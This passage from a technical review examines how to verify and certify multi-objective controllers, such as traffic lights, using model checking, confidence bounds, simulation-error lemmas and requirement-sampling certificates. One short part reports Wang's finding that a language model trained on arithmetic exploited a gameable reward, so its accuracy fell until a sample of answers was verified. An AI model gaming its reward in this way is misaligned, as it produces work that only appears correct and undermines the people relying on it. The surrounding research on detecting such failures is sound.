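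Korecki and colleagues argue that their design avoids the problem because it has only two options. This is true for drivers who care about a single objective, but not for everyone. In the first section's example, the stops network puts 0.55 on West–East and 0.45 on North–South, and the waits network puts 0.10 and 0.90. A driver with weights of (0.6, 0.4) for stops and waits gives West–East 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.37 and North–South 0.63. This driver cares more about stops but wants the light to change to North–South, so a vote for shorter waits helps them more than a vote for fewer stops.

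If stakeholders report exact weights and the measure averages them, they have an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose nine stakeholders report an average weight of 0.70 on stops and a tenth thinks it should be 0.60. An honest report from the tenth moves the average to 0.69, while a report of 0 moves it to 0.63. With two objectives, using the median report removes this incentive for people who want the result as close as possible to their own weight, because exaggerating can only leave the median where it is or push it further from that weight. With three or more objectives, there is no such simple solution.

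### The cost of reaching agreement

One might hope that stakeholders could avoid all this by talking until they agree. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication that can take. There are N agents, who may be people or AI systems, and M objectives, each a function of the state of the world. The agents start with different beliefs about the state. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expectations differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that in some cases any method of communication needs at least on the order of

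$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Cutting the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it. An earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), proves the bound by counting pairs of agents, of which there are 45 among ten agents and 4,950 among a hundred.

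The number of possible situations can matter more than either. For a class of methods in which each message changes beliefs only gradually, the bound rises to the order of

$$M N^2 \big( D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon) \big)$$

where D is the number of states and ν is the distance between the agents' initial beliefs. A traffic light that reads six occupancy levels in ten steps each has a million states. With two objectives, ten agents, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the first expression is about 1,300 and the second about 20 million, ignoring constant factors.

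Nayebi also shows that agreement is always possible in principle, with a number of messages of at most the order of

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2 \delta^2}$$

For agents with limited computing power, the guarantees are far weaker, and the time they allow for grows exponentially. Nayebi advises settling on a small set of objectives and concentrating on situations where safety is at stake. The lower bounds describe the worst case, so a typical group of residents may not need that long.

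They also concern agreement about predictions. Two drivers can agree exactly that the mixed policy scores 0.6 on stops and 0.7 on waits, and still want different policies because they weigh the scores differently. Grouping stakeholders reduces the communication needed, since replacing 1,000 drivers with two representatives cuts N² from a million to four. But each representative must first settle the disagreements within their group, using one of the same contested rules.

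## What can be proved about a controller by checking a model of its environment?

Residents who disagree about how to weigh stops against waits may still agree that nobody should wait very long at a red light. Whether a trained controller respects such a limit doesn't depend on anyone's preference weights. If a small enough model can describe the intersection, probabilistic model checking can compute exactly whether the controller respects the limit, instead of estimating it from simulated runs. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) reviews 25 years of the technique's applications.

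### Checking a policy step by step

The first step is to write the environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state. In an invented example, one car arrives at a red light on a side road. A state consists of the number of cycles the car has waited (0, 1, 2, 3 or more than 3) and the traffic on the main road (light or heavy). That makes ten waiting states, plus one for a car that has crossed. In each cycle the controller either switches the light, which lets the car cross, or keeps the main road green, which adds a cycle to the car's wait. Traffic is heavy for 30 per cent of arriving cars, and heavy traffic stays heavy the next cycle with probability 0.4.

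The next step is to record the action the trained policy takes in every state it can reach. Suppose the network switches whenever main-road traffic is light and never when it is heavy. Once the actions are fixed, only chance determines the next state, so the decision process becomes a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them.

The property to check has to be written in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. In probabilistic computation tree logic, "the chance that a car waits more than three cycles is at most 1 per cent" becomes

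$$P_{\le 0.01}(\lozenge\, \text{late})$$

The diamond means "eventually", and "late" is a label on the states in which the car has waited more than three cycles.

The last step is to compute the probability. Let xₖ be the chance of ending up late for a car that has waited k cycles and faces heavy traffic. A car that has waited three cycles is certain to be late, because the network won't switch, so x₃ = 1. Before that, the car is late only if traffic stays heavy, so xₖ = 0.4 xₖ₊₁. This gives x₀ = 0.4³ = 0.064, and for an arriving car

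$$P(\lozenge\, \text{late}) = 0.3 \times 0.064 = 0.0192$$

The network breaks the 1 per cent limit. For larger chains, a program called a model checker solves the same kind of equations.

The method needs only the actions the policy chooses, so it also suits the voting controller built by Korecki and colleagues. Each network's Q-values are misleading about the combined controller, but the chain contains the actions that controller takes. The state would have to include the votes.

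### Trained networks

Some policies choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extended the method to these. An earlier tool had followed only the most probable action in each state. They include every action the policy might take and weight its consequences by π(a|s), the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s:

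$$Tr(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Tr(s,a,s')$$

Here Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. If the network in the example switched 30 per cent of the time in heavy traffic, keeping the main road green would still be its most probable action, so the old shortcut would still give 1.92 per cent. The correct figure is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.4 × 0.7)³, or 0.46 per cent, which meets the limit.

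Gross and Spieker tested the method on simplified games:

| Game and property | Most probable action only | All actions | States (all actions) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road safely | 0.70 | 0.70 | 496 | 11 |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 15,625 | 1,325 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.00 | 1.00 | 40,960 | 1,313 |

In Crazy Climber, the shortcut changed the probability of a collision from 1 to 0. The property has no time limit, so a small chance of a bad move at each step is probably enough to make a collision certain. Building the chains, which involves querying the network in each state, took nearly all the time.

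Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, checked a network trained to maintain three bridges for 20 years on a shared budget that refills every four years. Each bridge has a condition rating from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). Under the network's policy, the probability that at least one bridge fails is 3.55 per cent. This check covered a chain of 27,856 states and took 51 seconds. The full decision process, which includes every possible action, has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. It was still small enough to check, and the result showed that the best possible policy has a failure probability of zero on the same budget.

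Checking the full model finds the true optimum, so the 3.55 percentage points are the network's exact regret on this property. A comparison with a reference set would give only a lower bound. The 3.55 points are exact only for the model, though, and Gross made up the model's deterioration rates.

The network's decisions were also more sensitive to the condition of the first bridge than to the condition of the other two. If each bridge served a different town, residents would want a separate failure probability for each. These could be computed from the same chain, but the published figure is the probability that at least one bridge fails.

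*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the tool to a benchmark built from about 17,000 hospital records, with 717 states and 25 combinations of drug and fluid doses. Across all possible policies, the probability of survival ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751. The trained network reached the maximum, which is unsurprising because it first learned to imitate an optimal policy computed by the model checker, and a safety mechanism then replaced any suboptimal action during further training.

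The network also had a weakness that its perfect score didn't reveal. In 93.4 per cent of states, its most important input was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Gross suggests that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Such a rule could fail on patients whom the model doesn't represent, and the records date from 2001 to 2012.

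### Several targets at once

A city usually has more than one target. Suppose switching the traffic light stops two cars on the main road when the road is quiet and ten when it is busy, and every car on the side road must eventually get across.

| Policy (invented) | Chance of a late car | Expected stops on the main road |
|---|---|---|
| Switch only in light traffic | 1.92% | 2.00 |
| Also switch after three cycles, whatever the traffic | 0% | 2.15 |
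| Switch in light traffic, and 30% of the time in heavy traffic | 0.46% | 3.00 |

*Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) defines three kinds of query about such trade-offs. An achievability query tests whether any single policy meets a set of targets together. In this example, a policy can meet targets of at most 1 per cent late cars and at most 2.10 stops, but none can if the stops target is lowered to 2.05. A numerical query gives the best value of one objective given limits on the others. With a 1 per cent limit on late cars, that value is 2.07 stops. A Pareto query returns the whole Pareto front, or Pareto curve, which here is the straight line between the first two policies in the table.

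The algorithm relies on the achievable points forming a convex shape with flat sides, which they do if the controller may choose between policies at random. Any mixture of two achievable points is then achievable too. The algorithm picks a set of weights and finds the policy with the best weighted sum. That policy's result is an achievable point, and no achievable point has a better weighted sum, so the whole shape lies on one side of a line through that point. Each new set of weights adds another point and another line, until the shape spanned by the points nearly matches the shape bounded by the lines. Forejt and colleagues found this method up to 150 times faster than the earlier one, which solved one large linear program.

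The curve provides a baseline for a learned policy. The randomly switching policy in the table comfortably passes the 1 per cent test, but another policy could make just as few cars late with only 2.12 stops. The randomly switching policy therefore causes 0.88 unnecessary stops for every car it lets through, which the 1 per cent test alone would not detect.

The policy that achieves 2.07 stops is a fair baseline only if random choices are acceptable. When a car has waited three cycles in heavy traffic, this policy switches at random 48 per cent of the time, so two drivers in identical situations can be treated differently. If a city objects to this, or if the controller is a network that always takes its highest-rated action, the baseline should be the best deterministic policy within the limit, which causes 2.15 stops.

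### Models too large to explore

Statistical model checking replaces the exact calculation with simulation, so it doesn't need to store the whole model. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) extended it to Pareto curves. Their program represents each policy by a single 32-bit number. At each state in a simulated run, the program combines this number with the state, scrambles the result and uses the scrambled value to pick an action. The same number always gives the same action in the same state, so the program can test a complete policy without storing a table of its actions.

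For each policy, the simulations give an average and a margin of error on every objective, which together form a box. The program draws a curve around the most pessimistic corners of these boxes. To have 90 per cent confidence that all the boxes are correct at once, it divides the 10 per cent allowance for error among the policies, so with 1,000 policies each gets 0.01 per cent.

D'Argenio and colleagues tried this on 40 benchmark problems. On one with about 2.7 billion states and two objectives, the program took 3 to 11 seconds, while exhaustive tools had found no answer after an hour. They measured the quality of each curve by the factor by which the points found must be scaled up to cover the true curve, so 1 is perfect. This factor was between 1.35 and 1.71 for a treasure-hunting problem with 532,000 states, but between 43 and 117 for a problem about carrying breakable bottles, with 41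 million states.

The poor results are unsurprising because the program tested fewer than 10,000 policies in each experiment and chose them blindly. An intersection model with 1,000 states and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies, nearly all of them senseless. In finite time, the method can therefore guarantee only that the points under its curve are achievable. If a learned controller falls below the curve, a better policy exists, with the stated confidence. A controller above the curve may be excellent, or the sampled policies may all have been bad.

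### A backup for a slow network

*Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking...* (Su, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) uses multi-objective queries to design a system around a learned controller. The controller, a neural network, was trained to drive on a simulated highway that paused while it chose each action. When the traffic kept moving during the decision, performance fell sharply. A fixed delay of 0.05 seconds did no harm, but with a delay of 0.3 seconds the probability of leaving the lane was 54 per cent.

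Su and colleagues propose a switch that hands control to a simpler, rule-based driver when the network's input arrives late. The switch can act after 0.1 or 0.2 seconds and hand over to either of two such drivers, which gives four configurations. They modelled it with clocks, then converted that model into a Markov decision process with four objectives: the cost of using the controllers, the share of time spent close to a collision, the share of time spent close to the car ahead, and lane departures. This process represents the network only by probabilities estimated from simulation, whereas Gross's chains query the network in each state.

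One set of four limits turned out to be achievable, and a slightly stricter set was not. For the stricter set, they introduced what they call a convex query, which finds the achievable point closest to the limits while respecting any hard constraints. The answer was a random mixture of the four configurations, which they then tested in the simulator with an average delay of 0.2 seconds:

| Measure | No switch, simulated | Mixture, predicted by the model | Mixture, simulated |
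|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision under 14.5 seconds | 10.0% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Gap to the car ahead under 4.0 seconds | 50.0% | 21.9% | 22.0% |
| Lane departure | 11.5% | 17.2% | 17.2% |

The predictions were very accurate, although the model's probabilities came partly from the same simulator. But the switch made lane departures more common. The lowest rate from any mixture of the four configurations was 16.4 per cent, still worse than having no switch. The model checker couldn't select leaving the network in control, because a model check finds the best option only among those the model's designers included, and that wasn't one of them.

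The software can handle large problems. On a graphics processor, it answered an achievability query on a model with 1.9 million states in 16 seconds. On a smaller model, it handled 100 objectives in about two seconds, while Storm, a widely used model checker, exceeded the 1,000-second time limit with ten objectives.

### Designing for uncertain preferences

All these queries need limits or weights, and people may not know their exact weights. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (Chen, Boggess and colleagues, 2022) replaces each weight with an interval. In its main example, a rescue robot must balance distance against the risk of passing through fire. The weight on distance lies between 0.2 and 0.7, and the weight on risk between 0.5 and 0.9. Since the two must sum to one, the possible (distance, risk) weights run from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.5).

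The method first finds the best route at each end of this range. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), the best route has an expected distance of 6.66 and a risk of 1.12. With (0.2, 0.8), it has an expected distance of 8.89 and no risk. Distance must therefore lie between 6.66 and 8.89, and risk between 0 and 1.12.

The program then builds a multi-strategy, which may permit several actions in a state. A multi-strategy is sound if the robot stays within the bounds whichever permitted actions it takes. To find the sound multi-strategy that forbids the fewest actions, the program solves an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. If fire blocks one permitted road, the robot can take another without a new calculation. The largest model in the experiments, with 113,901 states, took less than a minute. For a model of team formation with only 12,475 states, the program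 had not found a solution after an hour, so the number of states alone doesn't determine the difficulty.

Soundness limits each objective separately, so it does not guarantee a good trade-off between them. A route with a distance of 8.89 and a risk of 1.12 would satisfy both bounds, although it is as long as the safe route and as risky as the short one. In the rescue example, the multi-strategy happens to permit only the two good routes.

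The weakness becomes serious when the intervals cover people who disagree, a use that Chen and colleagues suggest. At the invented intersection from the first section, the best policies at the two ends of such an interval are the groups' favourites, which score (1, 0) and (0, 1). The bounds on both objectives run from 0 to 1, so even a policy that scores (0, 0) counts as sound. Intervals therefore suit one person who is unsure but poorly describe two groups who each know what they want.

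Chen and colleagues also tested their approach on 100 people recruited online. Participants stated their preferences about a delivery robot's distance, risk and number of packages by entering weights, rating the objectives, comparing the objectives in pairs, and comparing routes. The differences between the four answers determined each person's intervals. Participants then saw a plan based on their preferences next to an arbitrary one that violated them, without being told which was which. They chose the preference-based plan 63 per cent of the time, which is significantly better than chance, but the rest of the time they chose a plan that contradicted the preferences they had just given. Some may have answered carelessly, or the weights may have missed something they cared about.

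In a second comparison, people rated a multi-strategy as more informative than a single plan in 71 per cent of answers, and as more satisfying in 56 per cent. They showed no significant preference for either.

### What limits a proof

Each detail added to the model multiplies the number of states. The traffic light has a million possible occupancy readings. Recording which road has green and how long the first car on each road has waited, as one of five levels, raises the total to 50 million states. Adding the share of votes for fewer stops, in steps of 10 per cent, raises it to 550 million. At the speed of the bridge check, building a chain of that size would take about 12 days, if the computer didn't run out of memory first. A policy may never reach most of these states, but at a busy intersection it reaches many. The tools used by Gross and Spieker also need discrete states and actions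 and a memoryless policy.

Coarser steps make the model smaller but less accurate, and inaccuracies can change the verdict. In the side-road example, the network that switches only in light traffic fails the 1 per cent test because heavy traffic persists with probability 0.4. If the true probability were 0.3, the chance of a late car would be 0.81 per cent and the network would pass. Su and colleagues tested their model's sensitivity by changing its probabilities by up to 15 per cent in either direction, and the typical results barely changed. The next section covers how to guard against larger errors.

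Even with a perfect model, a proof is relevant to alignment only if stakeholders care about the property it proves, and small differences in how that property is worded can matter to them. The policy that switches 30 per cent of the time in heavy traffic makes 0.46 per cent of all cars late. A commuter who always arrives in heavy traffic is late 1.5 per cent of the time, so the policy passes the test for the average driver but fails it for this commuter. Both figures come from the same chain and differ only because the calculations start in different states.

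A limit can also omit a requirement that everybody took for granted. The example required every car to cross eventually. Without that requirement, the policy with the fewest stops under the 1 per cent limit would never switch the light for a car that is already late, because a late car counts towards the limit only once, however long it waits. Up to one driver in a hundred would wait forever, and the model checker would still confirm that the policy meets the limit.

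## How much evidence supports a claim about situations and requirements that were not tested?

A model checker gives an exact answer about one property of one model. A city also wants to know how a traffic light will behave on a real street, and whether it will meet requirements that nobody thought to check. Test results can fail to answer these questions because there were too few runs, the simulator differs from the street, or the tests leave out something people care about.

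### Too few runs

If every run's return lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of an average without any assumption about how the returns are spread. In the form used by Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, the average v̂ of n independent runs and the policy's true value v satisfy

$$|\hat v - v| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 runs, the number Korecki and colleagues made at each demand level, the margin at 95 per cent confidence is 0.136. The first section gave a margin of about 0.02 for 100 runs, but only by assuming a standard deviation of 0.1. Without that assumption, a margin of 0.02 takes about 4,600 runs.

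Checking several estimates at once requires only a somewhat wider margin of error. Measuring two groups' utilities at six demand levels gives twelve estimates. Dividing the 5 per cent allowance for error among them gives 95 per cent confidence in all twelve and widens the margin for each from 0.136 to 0.176.

A worse problem arises when the same runs both select a policy and judge it. If an engineer tries 50 versions and reports the best score, part of that score is probably luck. Seldonian algorithms, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoid this by holding back data. The user states limits on undesirable behaviour, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return that respects them. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes the version with several limits, each with its own allowance δⱼ for error. If gⱼ(π) is positive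 when policy π exceeds limit j, the condition is

$$\Pr\big(g_j(\pi) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta_j \quad \text{for every } j$$

The probability refers to chance variation in the data, which might make a bad policy look good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes the usual steps. The algorithm splits the data in two, uses one part to pick a candidate policy, and uses the other to compute an upper confidence bound on the policy's undesirable behaviour. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

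Suppose a city allows at most 5 per cent of cars to wait more than two minutes. In 1,000 held-back runs of the candidate, the average share is 2 per cent. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality adds a margin of 3.9 points, so the upper bound is 5.9 per cent and the candidate fails. With 2,000 runs and the same average, the bound is 4.7 per cent and it passes. A candidate can therefore fail just because there was too little data.

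*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to several objectives, using only records of an existing policy. The user supplies preference weights, and the new policy must be no worse than the old one on any objective, with high probability and up to a small tolerance. One method limits how far the new policy can depart from the old one for each state and action, with tighter limits where the data are less reliable. The other estimates the new policy's returns by reweighting the old records, and requires the lower confidence bound for each objective to be at least as high as the old policy's return.

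The researchers tested both new methods on 100 random grid worlds where an agent had to reach a goal quickly and avoid pits. Policies trained only on the weighted sum often did worse than the old policy on one of the two objectives, however much data they had. The new methods kept the rate of such failures below the researchers' limit of 10 per cent.

The researchers also used hospital records of 20,954 patients with sepsis. One objective was survival, and the other penalized treatments that doctors rarely gave.

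| Policy | Weights (survival, common treatment) | Survival score | Rare-treatment penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | – | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weighted sum only | (1, 0) | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| With constraints | (1, 0) | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Weighted sum only | (1, 1) | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| With constraints | (1, 1) | 86.8 | 2.5 |

With all the weight on survival, the constraints kept the use of rare treatments from doubling, but the policy barely improved on the doctors. Adding weight on common treatments raised the constrained policy's survival score by 20 points. A guarantee against getting worse therefore doesn't make up for badly chosen weights. The scores are estimates from old records, and Satija and colleagues warn against taking them as a sign that the policies are ready for use.

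At an intersection, the old policy would be the existing signal. A guarantee that the new policy will be no worse doesn't help a group that the existing signal already serves badly. Records from that signal also can't support claims about actions it never took. In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) explains that reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions if the records don't cover the states a new policy would visit.

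Many cities will buy a finished controller. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the policy it returns but can't regulate one that somebody else trained. A city could still run the safety test on fresh data, but it could then only accept or reject the controller.

### Certificates that change with the traffic

*Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a learning algorithm that reports a confidence interval for its policy's expected return and an upper limit on the policy's regret before each run. The algorithm counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state. It uses these counts to compute an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of value, and picks the actions with the highest optimistic estimates. With high probability, the optimistic estimate is at least the best possible return and the pessimistic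 one is at most the current policy's return, so regret can't exceed the difference between them.

Such certificates can give early warning of changes. In a simulation with 10 states and 40 actions, the researchers changed the mix of situations after two million runs. The policy's regret and the certificate both jumped, although the algorithm could not observe the regret. The correlation between them was 0.94. A traffic light with such a certificate might alert engineers when a bridge closure diverts unfamiliar traffic to it.

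However, small certificates need a great deal of data. With S states, A actions and H steps per run, the number of runs with a certificate above ε is at most of the order of

$$\frac{SAH^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. For a light with 1,000 states, two actions and 720 decisions an hour, and a tolerance of a tenth of the maximum return, the first term is 200,000 hours, or 23 years. No algorithm can avoid that term in the worst case. The second term is about 10 trillion hours, though Dann and colleagues believe that better analysis can reduce it.

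The certificates also concern the expected return, so they don't measure how much individual runs vary. A deep Q-network doesn't keep counts for each state. Steier recommends deploying a policy only once its certificate is below the desired tolerance, but warns that applying formulas for simple linear models to the features of an arbitrary deep network can give false confidence.

### A simulator that differs from the street

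Running a policy enough times in the simulator gives its value there almost exactly. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the difference between that value and the policy's value on the street.

Suppose that in every state, the simulator's probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones by at most ε_T in L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. This sum counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra, so a distance of 0.02 means that 1 per cent of the probability is in the wrong place. Suppose also that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the simulator's rewards are wrong by at most ε_R. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the lemma as

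$$|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat V^{\pi}(s)| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where V is the real value and V̂ the simulated one. With γ = 0.95, correct rewards and a transition error of 0.02, the bound is 0.95 × 0.02 / (2 × 0.0025) = 3.8. The highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If the simulator gives a policy a value of 15, its real value could be anywhere between 11.2 and 18.8.

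The formula is too pessimistic because its proof adds another 1 per cent of misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds 100 per cent. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the two distributions still overlaps. At least 99 per cent of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least 0.99ᵗ remains. This gives a smaller bound:

$$|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat V^{\pi}(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)}$$

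| Discount factor | Transition error | Highest possible value | Original bound | Smaller bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 100 | 198 | 66.4 |

No formula based on the same information can guarantee a smaller error, because the error can be this large. For example, traffic in a simulator might always flow and earn a reward of 1 per step, while on the real street each step brings a 1 per cent chance of permanent gridlock, which earns nothing. With γ = 0.95, the simulated value is 20 and the real value is 16.8.

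Training in the simulator doubles the possible loss for the same reason that errors in estimated weights count twice, so the chosen policy's regret on the street can be as high as 6.4.

The lemma also needs an error limit that holds in every state, which is hard to establish. Even if only two next states are possible, limiting the L1 error to 0.02 requires estimating each one's probability to within 0.01. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 18,400 observations of a single action in a single state.

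Jiang proves that a simulator that is wrong about a single state–action pair can, in the worst case, save an agent no real-world experience. In his example, a grid has a wall with a single gate, and the only reward lies behind the gate. The simulator is correct except that it shows the gate as solid wall. An agent that knows there is one mistake, but not where, still has to try every part of the wall. Jiang also gives conditions under which an agent can repair the simulator efficiently, by trying its best policy in the real world and correcting the transitions where the results differ.

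### Tests in altered environments

When engineers can't bound a simulator's error, they can at least change the simulator and see whether the policy still works. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues did this with Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). They edited the games' memory to produce more than 200 variations, most of them easier than the original. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken must cross a road, all the cars stand still. In a version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stops moving after it returns the ball.

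Deep learning agents trained on 200 million frames of the original games, then played one variation of each of 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of these agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the variations, and the others lost even more. About 130 people practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. They did better on 13 of the variations than on the originals, slightly worse on one, and clearly worse only on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

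A possible reason can be seen in Pong, where the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can learn to watch the paddle instead. This works only while the paddle keeps moving. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels coped better with changes of colour, but most still failed when the gameplay changed. The best of them, which used decision trees, lost less than 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 games.

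The results from Blüml and colleagues show that an agent can score high in its training environment and still have a serious weakness. The figure of 10 out of 15 doesn't measure how often agents fail in general, because they chose variations on which most agents had already done badly. One of the agents was a deep Q-network, the type of network used in the 2023 traffic light experiment. In that experiment, cars that left at one end of a road came back at the other. A network could learn that an empty approach means the cars are about to return, which is false on a real street at night. Removing most of the cars would make the task easier for any human operator and might expose such a shortcut.

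### Requirements nobody wrote down

Even with a perfect simulator and unlimited runs, tests measure only what somebody chose to measure. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) proves a limit on what a stand-in measure can establish. Suppose two worlds produce the same observations, but whatever succeeds in one fails in the other. If the best policy scores 0.9 in each, then in at least one of them a learner that never checks the real outcome has at least a 50% chance of a regret of 0.4 or more. More observations of the stand-in don't help. Counting stops has a milder form of this problem, because the count is the same whether or not waiting drivers turn off their engines.

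Checking a small sample of real outcomes can be enough. When Wang trained a language model on arithmetic with a reward that it could exploit, accuracy fell from 82 to 32 per cent. Verifying 5 per cent of the answers raised accuracy to 98 per cent, as high as verifying all of them did. However, this approach only covers outcomes that someone has thought to check.

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua treat written requirements as a sample from a larger population. They call their framework Aligned-PAC learning, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Each requirement has three parts: a loss ℓ that scores behaviour in a situation, a distribution D of situations, and a threshold τ for the acceptable average loss. If 𝒯 is the distribution from which requirements come, the misalignment of policy π is the probability that it violates a randomly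 drawn one:

$$\Pr_{(\ell, D, \tau) \sim \mathcal{T}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell(\pi, x)\big] > \tau \,\Big]$$

Here are four equally likely requirements for a traffic light, with losses from 0 to 1:

| Requirement (invented) | Threshold | Loss of controller A | Loss of controller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few stops in ordinary traffic | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Short waits in ordinary traffic | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
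| Queue clears after a concert | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Ambulances get through | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Average loss | – | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Share of requirements violated | – | 25% | 0% |

Controller A has the lower average loss because it does so well in ordinary traffic. The thresholds remove this advantage because, once a controller meets a requirement, further improvement on it doesn't count and so can't compensate for the queue after the concert. Each requirement also has its own distribution of situations, so concerts count fully even if they happen only twice a year.

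The thresholds also discard information. The measure treats losses of 0.05 and 0.28 in ordinary traffic the same, though drivers would notice the difference. It also treats a violation by 0.001 like one by 0.25. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua offer a version that squares the size of each violation, which gives controller A a score of 0.25²/4, or about 0.016.

### A certificate for unseen requirements

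Their certificate is a test that draws n requirements at random, draws k fresh situations for each, and accepts the controller only if its average loss is within the threshold for every requirement. This test relies only on random sampling, whereas the query tests in the section on regret relied on the agent being rational.

Suppose a city wants 95 per cent confidence that at most 5 per cent of requirements are violated by more than 0.1. The calculation has two steps:

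- If a controller violates a requirement by more than γ = 0.1, the chance that k situations fail to reveal it is at most exp(−2kγ²). With k = 35, this is exp(−0.7), or just under one half.
- If the controller violates more than 5 per cent of requirements by that much, each draw therefore exposes it with a probability of at least 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The chance that it passes n draws is at most exp(−0.025n), which falls below 0.05 at n = 120.

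The city needs 120 requirements and 35 situations for each, or 4,200 in total, and the controller must pass all 120. The general formula for the chance that such a bad controller passes is

$$\exp\Big(-n\,\varepsilon\,\big(1 - e^{-2k\gamma^2}\big)\Big)$$

where ε is the tolerated share of violations.

Measuring how much worse a controller does on the whole population than on its training requirements takes far more data. With the squared version of the score, the simplest method in the paper needs about 14,000 new requirements and 560,000 situations to estimate this gap to within 0.05. A more efficient method needs fewer situations, but the number of requirements must still grow with 1/ε², where ε is the margin of error, even if the exact score for each requirement is known.

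The certificate requires little testing partly because it allows good controllers to fail. If a controller's true loss is exactly at the threshold on every requirement, its measured loss will exceed some of the thresholds by chance, and it will almost certainly fail. To pass reliably, a controller needs true losses somewhat below the thresholds, or the city has to test more situations per requirement.

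A margin of 0.1 is also too large when the potential harm is serious. If the loss is the probability of a collision in a hazardous situation and the threshold is 0.01, a controller that crashes in 10 per cent of such situations is still within the margin. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes 3,466 situations per requirement, or about 416,000 in total.

Small groups of requirements need separate tests because a random sample can miss them. Suppose 1 per cent of the requirements concern wheelchair users, and a controller badly fails all of these but easily meets the rest. The chance that 120 random draws include none of them is 0.99¹²⁰, so the controller passes about 30 per cent of the time. Drawing 120 requirements from that group alone would reveal the failure.

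### What the certificate does not cover

The guarantee extends to unseen requirements only if they come from the same distribution as the tested ones. If the people who listed the requirements never thought of pedestrians, the controller can pass every test and still give pedestrians no time to cross. A longer list doesn't help if it contains many versions of the same idea. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose requirements and look for missing ones, but they note that it might share blind spots with the controller. The probabilities in the distribution also determine how much each requirement counts, so stakeholders can disagree about these probabilities as they do about weights.

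If the city draws all 4,200 situations from a simulator, the certificate applies only to the simulator, and extending it to real traffic brings back the errors described by the simulation lemma. The guarantee for a voting controller is also limited to the electorates in the test. A traffic light that passed with an evenly split electorate may violate requirements when nine in ten drivers want fewer stops.

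The 95 per cent figure means that a bad controller passes the test at most 5 per cent of the time. If nearly all the controllers submitted are bad, most of those that pass may still be bad. If engineers submit 20 bad versions, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Reusing the same 120 requirements is even riskier, because the engineers can adjust the controller until it passes on those requirements but not on others.

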